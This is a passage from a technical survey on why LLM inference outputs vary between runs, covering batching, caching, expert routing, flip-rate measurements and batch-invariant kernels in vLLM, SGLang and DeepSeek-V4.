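Restoring the cache to the same state before each run removed the remaining differences between repeated runs. Runs that used the cache still disagreed with runs that recomputed everything, probably because of how the keys were grouped, though the study did not examine the kernels to confirm this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also compared runs with and without prefix caching, and the generated text differed for 51.5% of prompts on Qwen3-8B and 30.0% on Mistral-7B. The first test, which holds everything fixed, must therefore fix the state of the cache too. The safest way is to start a new server for each run and send it the same requests in the same order.

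### Sums across GPUs and tuning tables

Large models add two more sources of variation. One is the all-reduce between GPUs. Xin and colleagues note that the software chooses the all-reduce algorithm based on the number of bytes sent for the batch, so a larger batch may change the order of addition.

The other route concerns mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small subnetworks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. The kernel that runs the experts takes its tile sizes from a pre-tuned table, using the row whose token count is nearest to the current batch's. A different row doesn't necessarily change the output. On the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Xin and colleagues found that all 18 tuned settings gave the same bits as the single setting in SGLang's deterministic mode. But the two variants of an attention kernel that disagreed on 31 of 32 log-probabilities differed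 only in tile width. Engineers can't tell from the source code which choices are harmless, so they have to measure them.

Results from one model don't carry over to another either. In standard vLLM, Llama-3.1-70B failed 19 of the 24 applicable tests in Xin and colleagues' set, and Qwen3-30B-A3B failed 2 of 23. In SGLang, Llama failed 9 of the 26 tests and Qwen failed 5.

### Which changes matter, and how much

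Cankaya varied the batch size and compared the results for the first request in the batch. Adding other requests usually changed those results, but some batch sizes gave identical bits. In decode, for example, a batch of four sometimes matched a batch of five. In prefill, the differences became rarer as the texts grew longer and disappeared above about 4,000 tokens.

Matrix sizes explain this pattern. In prefill, the number of rows is the batch size times the prompt length in tokens. One request of 4,000 tokens already keeps the GPU busy, so the software need not switch kernels when other requests join. In decode, each request adds only one row, and the software may use the same kernel for several neighbouring batch sizes. Groups of batch sizes with identical results became rarer as the KV cache grew, which Cankaya attributes to further changes in how the kernels divide their work. A test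 that compares only two batch sizes can pass by luck, so it should cover many sizes, with both short and long prompts.

Pipeline parallelism did not change the results. It gives each GPU some of the model's layers, so the GPUs pass results along without adding them together. Mistral Small 3 gave bit-for-bit identical results on one, two and four A100s.

Cankaya also roughly ranks the causes by the size of the numerical difference they produce. The number format comes first, then the choice of attention kernel, then the type of GPU. The last group contains batch size, the number of GPUs that share each multiplication, and the difference between prefill and decode. The ranking doesn't account for how often each cause occurs, so it is consistent with Thinking Machines' claim that batch size causes most of the variation users see. A server keeps the same number format between two requests, but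 its batch size can change with every token, and even a tiny difference can flip a token when the logit gap is small enough.

### When the neighbours' content matters

The text of neighbouring requests made no difference in any of Cankaya's experiments. Gond and colleagues explain that, in ordinary kernels, a request's sums contain only its own numbers, so its neighbours can change how the terms are grouped but not the terms themselves. This does not hold on some servers.

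One way to break it is to limit how many tokens an expert accepts. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) studies such limits as a way to stop one overloaded expert from delaying all the others. The limit is

C = γN̄,

where N̄ is the average number of tokens per expert and γ is a chosen capacity factor. Suppose a batch has 16 tokens, each token goes to one of four experts, and γ is 1.5. The average is four tokens, so each expert accepts six. If five earlier tokens have gone to the expert that our token needs, ours takes the last place. If six have, the expert is full and drops it. Under another rule the server drops the excess tokens at random. As long as every expert stays below its limit, the outputs are the same as without one.

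In another design, expert-choice routing, each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch, so a token from another request can displace one of ours. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) reports that with hundreds of experts, more than 40% of tokens can go unpicked in some layers. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows that an attacker whose requests share a batch with a victim's can exploit this dependence on the batch.

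A dropped token loses the expert's entire contribution, which may be far larger than a rounding error. Neither higher precision nor a fixed order of addition would help, because the network has computed something different. A test for this effect should check the last request in the batch as well as the first. If the server fills the expert's places in batch order, the first request always gets one, so a test that checks only that request, as Cankaya's did, would miss the problem.

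When number formats have very few bits, the content of other requests in the batch can also affect a result. Before converting values to FP8, software divides them by a scale so that they fit the format's narrow range. Xin and colleagues warn that some servers compute one scale for the whole batch. Suppose the scale maps the largest value in the batch to 448, the maximum in E4M3. If the largest value is 100, 1.1 becomes 4.928, rounds to 5 and converts back to about 1.116. If another request raises the largest value to 150, 1.1 becomes 3.285, rounds to 3.25 and converts back to about 1.088. A separate scale for each token, or one set in advance, avoids this.

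A request's output can change with the sampling settings of other requests in the batch. Xin and colleagues tested random sampling with a fixed seed in SGLang's deterministic mode. The output changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which draws only from the likeliest tokens. It stayed the same when every request used temperature sampling. It is therefore better to start a diagnosis with greedy decoding for the whole batch and test sampling later.

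### Fixed causes and unannounced changes

Hardware, library versions and number formats can all change the bits, but they can't explain why two requests to the same unchanged server differ. They matter when someone moves a model or updates the software. Between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, Cankaya measured differences of 1–5% in the numbers that pass between the layers of Qwen 2.5 7B. Between versions 12.8 and 12.9 there was no difference in any of the 29 layers checked, and NVIDIA's release notes list no change to the relevant A100 kernels. Different types of GPU can also approximate exponentials and square roots differently, so matching the order of addition may not be enough. (Cankaya's emulator, a program that runs on an ordinary processor, reproduces these approximations too.)

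A cause of variation that is fixed on each machine can still differ between a user's requests. If a provider has two types of GPU behind one web address, or is halfway through a software update, two identical requests may run on different hardware or software. An engineer can control for this by logging which machine served each request and comparing only replies from the same machine.

The provider may also have changed the model itself. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. A customer can't run the first test, because they can't control the batch, but they can send the same prompts many times in a short period each day. Batch effects show up within a day, and the same texts tend to come back, as they did in Thinking Machines' experiment with 1,000 requests. A new model would replace many of the usual texts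 from a certain date onwards. A new GPU or library might do the same, so a lasting shift is evidence that the provider changed something, but not that it changed the weights.

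## Measuring how often outputs change

Published figures for how often a language model's output changes range from about 0.2% to 100%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers count. The lowest figure is the share of tokens that changed, and the highest is the share of whole answers that changed. Both can be true of the same model if its answers are long.

### Setting up the comparison

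Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, run a set of fixed texts three times. They first run each text alone and record the five highest logits at every position. They then run each text alone again as a control, and finally in a batch, recording the logits of the same five tokens at each position. The control had no flips in any valid run they report, so the flips they found came from the batch.

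Only one factor should change between the runs, and if outputs might vary even under the same setting, each setting needs repeated runs as a control. *Same Request, Different Answer* did this for prefix caching by sending each mathematics problem four times, twice with the cache and twice without. It attributed a difference to the cache only when the two replies with the cache matched each other and the two without it also matched.

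Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, like Cankaya, feed both runs the same text throughout, so that one early flip doesn't count as hundreds. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) let the model write freely but stop counting at the first difference. Feeding in a fixed text takes much less compute, since one prefill pass compares thousands of positions, but prefill and decode use different kernels. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared the two phases on one model, and the 99.9th percentile of the change in the logit gap was 0.25 in both. Letting the model write freely tests the decode phase directly, but texts that flip early drop out of the count, so the stable texts supply most of the positions.

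It helps to count changes in logits, tokens, whole answers and scores separately. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, in BF16, increasing the batch size from 1 to 32 changed the logit gap at about half of all positions but the top token at only 1%. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty then fine-tuned the chat version of the model on school mathematics problems, and 53.8% of its answers contained at least one different token. That percentage doesn't measure how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

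Repeating the same pair of runs adds no evidence, because the same batch gives the same bits each time. Changing the batch size may not add any either. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same number of flips and the same spread of disturbances. A larger sample therefore has to come from more prompts and more varied batches. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty calculate error bars for a rate by resampling whole texts rather than single tokens, because the tokens within a text are not independent.

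Text length can also determine whether outputs change. With texts of 512 tokens, no logit gap changed at any of three batch sizes. With 384 tokens, none changed in a batch of 32, but about 54% changed in batches of 8 and 16. A test that used only 512-token texts would have made the model look deterministic, so a flip rate means little without the text length and batch size.

### Flip rates by logit gap

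Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the logit gap at every step on Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16, and how much it changed when the batch grew from one request to 32. They found 62 flips in 32,640 steps (0.19%) and none in the control. All 62 were among the 1,405 steps with a gap below 0.05, where 4.4% of tokens flipped. The largest change in the gap was 0.086, so a token with a gap slightly above 0.05 could also have flipped if the change at that step had been large enough.

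The limit of 0.05 does not apply to other formats. In a separate test on an NVIDIA L4 GPU, the same model had 45 flips in FP16, 320 in BF16 and none in FP32. The steps in BF16 are eight times larger than in FP16, and the disturbances were also eight times larger. In both formats, 99.9% of disturbances were no larger than six steps, which is 0.047 in FP16 and 0.375 in BF16. On the mathematics problems in BF16, the median gap at a flip was 0.125 and the largest was 0.5. In a version of the model trained to widen its gaps, a token flipped at a gap of 0.875.

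Chu and colleagues tested five larger models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, in BF16. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens flipped on two sets of mathematics problems and one of programming exercises. On the four chat models, the replacement token was always one of the top three. The fifth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. About 10% of its flips involved a token outside the top 50, which near-ties alone hardly explain. The largest change in any logit ranged from 0.52 on Llama-3.2-1B to 4.21 on Qwen2.5-7B, so anyone who wants to treat a certain gap as safe has to measure it for their own model and server.

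### What happens to the probabilities

Flip rates describe greedy decoding. When a server instead samples tokens at random, a change in a token's probability matters even if the ranking stays the same. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these changes by running ten questions 50 times in each setting, alongside other randomly chosen questions. They used four models, three types of NVIDIA GPU and a Huawei accelerator, all in BF16, and compared the probabilities only up to the first token where any run differed.

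Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the formula that turns logits into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens and a gap g between their logits, the probability of the leading token is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ),

and a small change δ in the gap changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.1.

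Fu and colleagues conclude that counting the tokens with intermediate probabilities in a single run may be enough to estimate how sensitive a text is. They also find that the variation is about the same for all the models and hardware they tested. This is hard to reconcile with Chu and colleagues' measurements, where the typical disturbance was five times larger on Qwen2.5-7B than on Llama-3.1-8B. The discrepancy may arise partly because shifting all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

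Researchers also disagree about how batch size affects variation, but their experiments compared different things. Fu and colleagues changed the other requests in the batch at each batch size, and found more variation in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues compared different types and numbers of GPUs at each batch size, and found less variation in larger batches. Only Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured what happens when a quiet server becomes busy, by comparing a request on its own with the same request in a batch. They found that the size of the batch made almost no difference, with the typical disturbance varying by 3% between batches of 2 and 64.

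### One prompt, 1,000 times

Thinking Machines generated 1,000 replies to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with Qwen3-235B, a 235-billion-parameter model, and got 80 different texts. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical, which is good evidence that batching had caused the variation.

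The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match less than 8% of the time, even though every reply began with the same 102 tokens. (The chance of a match is the sum of the squared shares of the 80 texts, which cannot exceed the largest share.) But this was one prompt, and a biography can continue in many equally good ways. Answers to a question that calls for a single word might never vary.

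*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated prompts at temperature zero and got different outputs about a quarter of the time from gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and less than a tenth of the time from Llama 3.1 8B. The gpt-4o-mini figure includes any other source of variation on OpenAI's side, so it doesn't measure the effect of the batch alone.

### Texts that part for good

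In the 350-request test by Gond and colleagues, the two texts typically matched for hundreds of tokens and then had almost no more matching stretches. They may still share many words after they diverge, but seldom at the same positions, because one extra word shifts every word after it.

Chu and colleagues tested whether a few flips account for all the later differences. Wherever the batched run flipped, they replaced the token's cached key and value with those from a repeatable run, then let the model continue. The rest of the text diverged without these replacements, but on four models an average of 0.93 to 2.35 replacements per text was enough to make every text match to the end.

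How often a first flip occurs depends on the traffic as well as the model. Gond and colleagues' own server checks tokens in groups against a repeatable calculation, and when one differs, it discards and regenerates the rest of the group. With 4,096 chat requests submitted all at once, it regenerated 0.32% of tokens. When chat requests arrived at 12 per second, the figure was 6.81%, even though the groups were smaller, which should have reduced it. This is likely because a queue of waiting requests keeps the batch size steady, while requests that arrive over time keep changing it. With prompts of about 7,000 tokens taken from scientific papers, all submitted at once, the figure was 10.97%. A benchmark run that keeps the server full may therefore be a poor guide to how often outputs change on the same server under live traffic.

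### From flips per token to changed answers

If each token flips with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n tokens pass without a flip is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each token has a 0.19% chance of changing, a 500-token text stays unchanged with probability 0.9981⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The table shows the same calculation for two of Chu and colleagues' rates, both measured on competition mathematics problems.

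| Flips per token | 100 tokens unchanged | 500 tokens unchanged | 2,000 tokens unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19% (Qwen2.5-0.5B, FP16) | 83% | 39% | 2% |
| 0.48% (Llama-3.1-8B, BF16) | 62% | 9% | 0.007% |
| 1.16% (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, BF16) | 31% | 0.3% | below 0.001% |

Flips are not independent. The risk of a flip depends on the logit gap, and small gaps are spread unevenly over a text. They are more common at the start of a sentence, where several tokens may be good candidates, than in the middle of a word, where the next token is nearly certain. The rounding errors aren't independent either, because two requests that go through the same sequence of batch shapes get the same errors and flip at the same token.

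The Feynman replies show that the risk of a change can vary from token to token. If the risk were a constant 0.19% per token, about 176 of 1,000 independent texts would change within the first 102 tokens. None of the replies changed in that span, and eight then changed at the same place in the same way.

When some texts are riskier than others, more of them survive than the formula predicts from the average rate. Suppose half of all texts never flip and the other half flip at 0.38% per token. The average is still 0.19%, but the share of 500-token texts that stay unchanged is

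½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9962⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 57%,

not 39%. The formula can still work well as an average over many different prompts. On the 256 mathematics problems that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used, the fine-tuned model flipped 197 times in about 30,000 tokens, and its answers had an average length of 119 tokens. From these numbers the formula predicts that 54% of answers change, and the measured share was 53.8%. It is much less safe for a single prompt, or for answers far longer than those that produced the rate.

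### Why reasoning models change more

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens per answer, so even a low flip rate leaves few answers unchanged. Yuan and colleagues compared two reasoning models with two ordinary chat models. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, varying the GPU type (L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives their BF16 results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder ones. The spreads are standard deviations across the 12 configurations.

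| Model | MATH500 answers that differed | Average position of first difference | Spread in answer length (tokens) | Spread in MATH500 score (points) | Spread in AIME score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 99.6% | 65 | 2,774 | 1.04 | 9.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 100% | 77 | 4,015 | 1.59 | 4.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2% | 104 | 53 | 0.83 | 1.71 |
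| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.6% | 38 | 124 | 0.94 | 1.92 |

Yuan and colleagues found earlier first differences than Gond and colleagues did because they looked for the first token on which any of 12 runs disagreed, and because they changed the hardware as well as the batch. The reasoning models did not consistently diverge earlier than the other models, but they produced more text after the first difference, and the length of that text varied more. This is partly because the test allowed the reasoning models 32,768 tokens per answer and the others only 2,048.

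Yuan and colleagues say reasoning models are so sensitive partly because their top two tokens are often very close in probability. Chu and colleagues' flip rates support this only in part. The reasoning model they tested flipped on 1.0% to 1.2% of tokens, more than the Llama models, but Qwen2.5-7B, which is not a reasoning model, reached 1.27% on the programming exercises.

Long answers seem to be at greater risk of changing because they contain more near-ties, each of which can flip, rather than because rounding errors build up as the text grows. Chu and colleagues compared the KV cache of a batched run with that of a repeatable run, token by token. The difference stayed flat until the first flip and then, on Llama-3.1-8B, jumped about 40-fold in the last layer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty likewise found that the typical disturbance varied by only about 5% with the position in the text.

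### When many answers change but the average does not

On MATH500, nearly every response from the reasoning models differed somewhere between configurations, yet the scores varied by only 1 to 1.6 points. Many differences are only in wording, and those that affect the final answer can correct it as well as make it wrong. Rounding in a batch of 32 is no better or worse than rounding in a batch of one, so there is no reason to expect more changes in one direction.

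Suppose k answers out of N change between right and wrong, each equally likely to go either way. The gains and losses mostly cancel, and the net change is typically about √k answers, which moves the score by

√k / N.

If 33 of 1,319 answers change, the number that differed when the load changed in the SGLang experiment, the score typically moves by about 0.4 points. If six of the 30 AIME problems change, it moves by about eight points. A standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME therefore amounts to fewer than three problems, and because it was calculated from 12 values, it has an error of about a fifth. Test size explains only part of the increase from larger tests to AIME. Going from 500 problems to 30 should increase the standard deviation about fourfold, but for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B it increased almost ninefold, probably because more of the AIME problems are at the limit of what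 the model can solve.

Averaging over several randomly sampled answers per problem reduces the spread further. For the same model on AIME in BF16, Yuan and colleagues found a spread across six configurations of 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem and 0.4 points with 64. With 64 answers, FP32 gave a larger spread (0.7 points), so most of the remaining spread is probably ordinary sampling noise, although Yuan and colleagues attribute the spread largely to limited precision. They recommend such averaging, with error bars, to anyone with enough computing power.

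Even if the average score stays the same, a changed answer can matter to the user who receives it, or to a safety tester who sees a refusal turn into compliance. The average can also change when the runs differ in more than rounding. *Same Request, Different Answer* compared cached and recomputed answers and found changes in both directions, with no detectable net effect on accuracy. But it also cites a study in which switching from one serving program to another moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

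The direction of the changes helps to tell the two situations apart. McNemar's test, a standard method, excludes the answers that stayed right or stayed wrong and checks whether the rest are split evenly between right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right. If 33 answers change, chance alone produces a split at least as uneven as 20 to 13 about 30% of the time. It produces one at least as uneven as 28 to 5 less than once in 10,000 tries, so a split like that is a reason to look for a bug.

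## Making each GPU operation independent of the batch

A server can prevent the token flips that batching causes by adding the numbers for each token in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Most operations already meet this requirement. Multiplying each number by a constant, for example, involves no sum. Thinking Machines notes that even this depends on the code, because some CPU kernels process most of an array with one kind of instruction and the rest with another, and the two may round differently. The operations that need work are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, and also the all-reduce if several GPUs share the model.

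The order may still depend on the request itself. A kernel can group a row of 4,096 numbers one way and a row of 8,192 another way, because a model's rows have the same length in every batch.

### Normalisation and matrix multiplication

A batch-invariant RMSNorm kernel gives each row to a single core, which adds up the row's squares in a fixed order. In a large batch, each core handles several rows in turn, and the order within each row stays the same. In a small batch, some cores have no row. An ordinary kernel would split rows to use those cores, but the batch-invariant kernel leaves them idle. Thinking Machines considers this acceptable because a small batch takes little time. A kernel could instead split every row into the same number of parts at all batch sizes, which would speed up small batches but slow down large ones.

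How much slower a batch-invariant kernel runs depends heavily on how well it is written. Gond and colleagues timed two batch-invariant versions against SGLang's standard kernel, which is not batch-invariant. The Thinking Machines version, written in the GPU programming language Triton, was up to 50% slower. A Python version was up to seven times slower, largely because it runs each step of the calculation as a separate operation.

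For matrix multiplication, the simplest solution is to compile one configuration and use it for all batch sizes. This fixes the tile size and the tensor-core instruction, and it rules out split-K. The kernel must pad a small batch to fill the instruction, so most of the computation is on padding. Fixed tiles also waste time at some matrix sizes. For example, a GPU with 132 cores processes 132 tiles in one round but needs a second round for the 133rd. An ordinary library would avoid this by changing the tile size.

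Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernels were about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication. Gond and colleagues found a much larger slowdown with the same kernels on one of the multiplications in Llama-3.1-8B, where cuBLAS peaked at 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel at 194, which is 63% less. They attribute the gap to the kernel not using split-K or newer hardware features. Split-K mainly helps small batches, and kernels normally reach their top speed on large ones, so the hardware features probably explain most of the difference in peak speed.

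A fixed order of addition need not make matrix multiplication much slower, at least for the two models that Xin and colleagues later tested on H100 GPUs. They replaced cuBLAS with DeepGEMM, an open-source library whose kernels can be batch-invariant. On average, the multiplications took 0.99 times as long as with cuBLAS on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 1.02 times as long on Llama-3.1-70B.

### Fixing the size of each attention split

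Attention must also group the keys the same way no matter how the server divides a request between prefill, decode and the cache. The server therefore writes the new keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel starts, so that the kernel reads all of them in one layout.

The remaining problem is split-KV, which divides a long cache among several cores. Thinking Machines fixes the size of each split and lets the number of splits vary. With a fixed size of 256, a request with 1,000 keys gets splits of 256, 256, 256 and 232 keys. A kernel could also stop splitting altogether, but a single request with a long text would then leave much of the GPU idle.

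Fixing the size of each split, rather than the number of splits, keeps the order of addition the same. Suppose the kernel always makes four splits. When the server decodes token 600, the kernel divides 600 keys into splits of 150. When the server prefills all 1,000 tokens together, each split has 250 keys, and token 600 uses two whole splits and 100 keys of the third. If each split instead has 256 keys, the boundaries that affect token 600 come after keys 256 and 512 in both cases. The kernel then always sums over groups of 256, 256 and 88 keys for that token and combines the three subtotals in a fixed order.

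The drawback is that the number of splits no longer adapts to the number of idle cores. A request with 1,000 keys gets four splits even when the server is empty, and a request with 100,000 keys gets 391 even when the server is busy.

### What a batch-invariant server costs

Thinking Machines ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM on one GPU and requested 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each. The standard server took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42, so unoptimised attention code accounted for at least 13 of the 29 extra seconds. Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, compared with 61.5% for the 42-second vLLM run.

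Users may notice a larger slowdown than such figures suggest, because requests queue when a server is near its limit. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second when all requests were available from the start. When chat requests arrived at 12 per second, deterministic mode raised the median completion time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. At 18 per second, it raised the median from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds, and the slowest 1% of requests took over 71 seconds instead of over 17.

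These figures are for an early version of the mode. Xin and colleagues repeated the test at 12 to 18 requests per second on a 2026 version of SGLang and a faster model of H100. The median was 39% to 49% higher than the standard server's, whereas in the earlier test it had been between two and almost four times as high. They also found that the mode ran 1.76 times as fast on the newer version in a test without arrival times.

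All requests in a batch go through the same kernels, so one request that needs repeatable output slows down the others. Gond and colleagues measured 845 tokens per second with ten ordinary requests and 931 with eleven. When the eleventh request required determinism, the whole batch switched to the batch-invariant kernels, and throughput fell by 56%, to about 415. A server could batch deterministic and ordinary requests separately, but smaller batches use the GPU less efficiently.

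### The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang

Both serving programs now have a mode that replaces the batch-dependent kernels. Users turn it on in vLLM by setting VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1, and in SGLang by starting the server with --enable-deterministic-inference. Xin and colleagues list what each mode changed in the versions they ran, vLLM 0.26.0 and a 2026 development version of SGLang.

| Operation | Standard settings | SGLang's deterministic mode | vLLM's batch-invariant mode |
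|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | cuBLAS, which picks a kernel by matrix size | DeepGEMM | A Triton kernel for linear layers, cuBLAS without split-K |
| Attention (FlashAttention-3) | Number of splits depends on the batch | No splitting | No splitting |
| All-reduce | Method depends on message size | Fixed tree of additions | Fixed tree of additions |
| Experts | Tuning-table row nearest the batch's token count | One fixed configuration | One fixed configuration |
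| Sampling | Default sampler | PyTorch's sampler | Unchanged |

With this attention kernel, both modes avoid splitting altogether, which is simple and safe but slow for long texts at low load. LMSYS's 2025 announcement described attention kernels with a fixed split size, so the design has changed or differs between kernels.

vLLM's batch-invariant mode now supports more hardware. An earlier version of its *Batch Invariance* documentation required an NVIDIA GPU of the H100's generation or newer. The current version also lists NVIDIA's previous generation (which includes the A100), three groups of AMD Instinct GPUs, and Intel GPUs that can run Triton. For Huawei's chips, vLLM Ascend's *Batch Invariance* lists the Atlas A2 and A3 and requires a special library of operations.

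A model may not be batch-invariant even on a supported GPU. In *Batch-invariance*, a student seminar report, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested vLLM's first code for the mode, and none of their small models passed. They did not test Qwen3-8B, the model for which the developers had claimed success. When Xin and colleagues tested the 2026 versions, both modes passed every applicable test on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. SGLang's mode also passed all 26 tests with Llama-3.1-8B on a B200. For mixture-of-experts models, vLLM's mode raises an error instead of running kernels that lack batch-invariant support, so the output does not vary unnoticed.

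SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists three attention libraries that work with the deterministic mode, but one of them, FlashInfer, can't be combined with prefix caching. With the Triton library, prefill and decode seldom give identical results, and the sampling settings of another request in the batch can still change a seeded sample. Neither program's mode guarantees identical bits when the number of GPUs changes.

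### DeepSeek-V4's two attention kernels

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of mixture-of-experts models, describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole model. DeepSeek says it uses them to get bitwise identical results in every stage of training and in inference, partly to make faults easier to trace.

DeepSeek's attention design keeps the order of additions fixed without the idle cores this usually causes. Suppose 132 cores have to process 140 texts, one text per core. The first round uses every core, but the second has only eight texts and leaves 124 cores idle. DeepSeek therefore uses one kernel for the full rounds, with one core per text, and a second kernel for the last, partly filled round, with several cores per text. The batch determines which kernel processes a text, so both kernels must produce bitwise identical results. DeepSeek designed the second kernel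 to add the numbers in the same order as the first, and its cores exchange intermediate results through fast shared memory.

For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek uses DeepGEMM throughout and avoids split-K in most cases. It uses split-K for one multiplication that has only 24 outputs per token and would otherwise be too slow. The kernel stores each part of the sum separately, and a second kernel adds the parts in a fixed order. Repeated runs of the same batch therefore give the same result, but the result is batch-invariant only if the number of parts doesn't change with the batch, which *DeepSeek-V4* does not specify. For training, DeepSeek also removed atomic additions from the backward pass of attention by giving each core its own buffer and adding up the buffers in a fixed order.

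The report calls the overhead of batch-invariant decoding "negligible" and claims that the matrix multiplications match or beat split-K in most major scenarios. Its description of the kernels gives no timings to support either claim. Both are plausible given Xin and colleagues' results with DeepGEMM, but those results don't cover DeepSeek's attention kernels.

### The same sum on one GPU or eight

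Batch-invariant kernels do not give the same bits when the number of GPUs changes. There are two ways to divide a matrix multiplication among GPUs. Each GPU can compute some of the outputs, in which case every sum stays whole. Or each can compute part of every sum, and an all-reduce then adds the parts. With two GPUs and a sum of eight tiles of products, t₁ to t₈, the second method gives

(((t₁ + t₂) + t₃) + t₄) + (((t₅ + t₆) + t₇) + t₈).

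A single GPU would add the tiles one after another from t₁ to t₈ and could get a different result. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* solves this with a fixed tree:

((t₁ + t₂) + (t₃ + t₄)) + ((t₅ + t₆) + (t₇ + t₈)).

One GPU can compute the whole tree of eight tiles. Two GPUs can each compute one half and then add the two results. Four can each take a pair of tiles, and eight can each take one tile. The additions are grouped the same way in every case, as long as the all-reduce between GPUs follows the upper levels of the tree. With T tiles and C GPUs, each GPU adds its T/C tiles in log₂(T/C) levels, and the all-reduce performs the remaining log₂ C levels.

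The researchers tested these tree-based invariant kernels with seeded random sampling on one, two, four and eight GPUs and at three batch sizes, for 12 configurations in all. For each AIME problem, standard BF16 inference with Qwen3-8B produced 12 different texts. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to an average of 7.87, and adding the tree-based kernels reduced it to one. The probabilities also matched exactly. The researchers repeated the test on a second type of GPU, but the tree guarantees identical results only across different numbers of the same type of GPU.

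The average was near eight texts, although batch-invariant kernels should give at most four across four GPU counts. The extra variation came from the all-reduce. With one or two GPUs, batch size made no difference, because a sum of at most two parts has only one grouping. With four or eight GPUs, each of the three batch sizes could give its own text, for a total of up to 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8.

Tree-based kernels need extra memory for the subtotals, and the paper's matrix multiplication reached only 63% of cuBLAS's speed in BF16. For Qwen3-8B on four H20 GPUs, batch-invariant kernels added 10% to 33% to the total time, and the tree-based ones added another 5% to 30%. Together they added 22% to 63%, depending on the lengths of the prompt and the reply. The researchers had not yet optimised the kernels and expect the overhead to fall.

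### Fixing the choice of kernel

The deterministic modes use one conservative kernel for each operation. Xin and colleagues argue that this gives up more speed than necessary. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant once their settings are fixed, but servers choose the kernel and its settings by looking at the batch. Their system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and makes the choice independent of the batch. It relies on a sufficient condition:

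kernels are batch-invariant and kernel selection is batch-invariant ⇒ the server's output is batch-invariant.

A kernel is independent of the batch if, with its settings fixed, the order in which it adds a request's values depends only on that request. The choice of kernel and settings must also depend only on the model, the deployment and the request. Finally, a request's output must be mathematically a function of its own input alone, which excludes mixture-of-experts models that limit how many tokens an expert accepts. When these three conditions hold, a request goes through the same additions in the same order in every batch.

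The condition is not necessary, because two different kernels sometimes give the same bits. Taking advantage of this would require measuring which kernels match, and FlashAttention-3 has 18,472 configurations on the H100 for one common model dimension in BF16. Measuring each configuration once would take 4.8 days on a four-GPU machine. Detent avoids these measurements by never relying on two different kernels to give the same bits.

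An engineer first writes the rules for choosing a kernel as a program in a restricted version of Python and marks the inputs that come from the batch, such as its token count. The server runs the same program to choose its kernels, so the results of analysing the program apply directly to the server.

A solver then traces which values in the program depend on which others. It looks for the smallest set of values to replace with constants so that no final choice depends on the batch. For FlashAttention-3 on Llama-3.1-70B, the program has 8,076 values, of which 26 are final choices, and three of those depend on the batch. For the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16 choices depend on the batch. Fixing the row of the tuning table removes this dependence for 14 of them, and two more constants remove it for the other two.

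Finally, a tuner picks the constants that run fastest on a sample of the expected traffic. It assumes that different types of kernel run one after another, so that the total time for a set of constants a is

T(a) = C + Σ T_f(a_f),

where T_f(a_f) is the time for kernels of type f and C is the time for everything else. The tuner can then find the fastest constants for each type separately. On Qwen3-30B-A3B this reduced the search from 1,607,040 combinations to 3,020 candidates, of which the tuner measured 76. Kernels of different types do affect one another slightly, by at most 1.04% of the GPU time on this model. The tuner's choice could therefore be up to 2.1% slower than the best combination.

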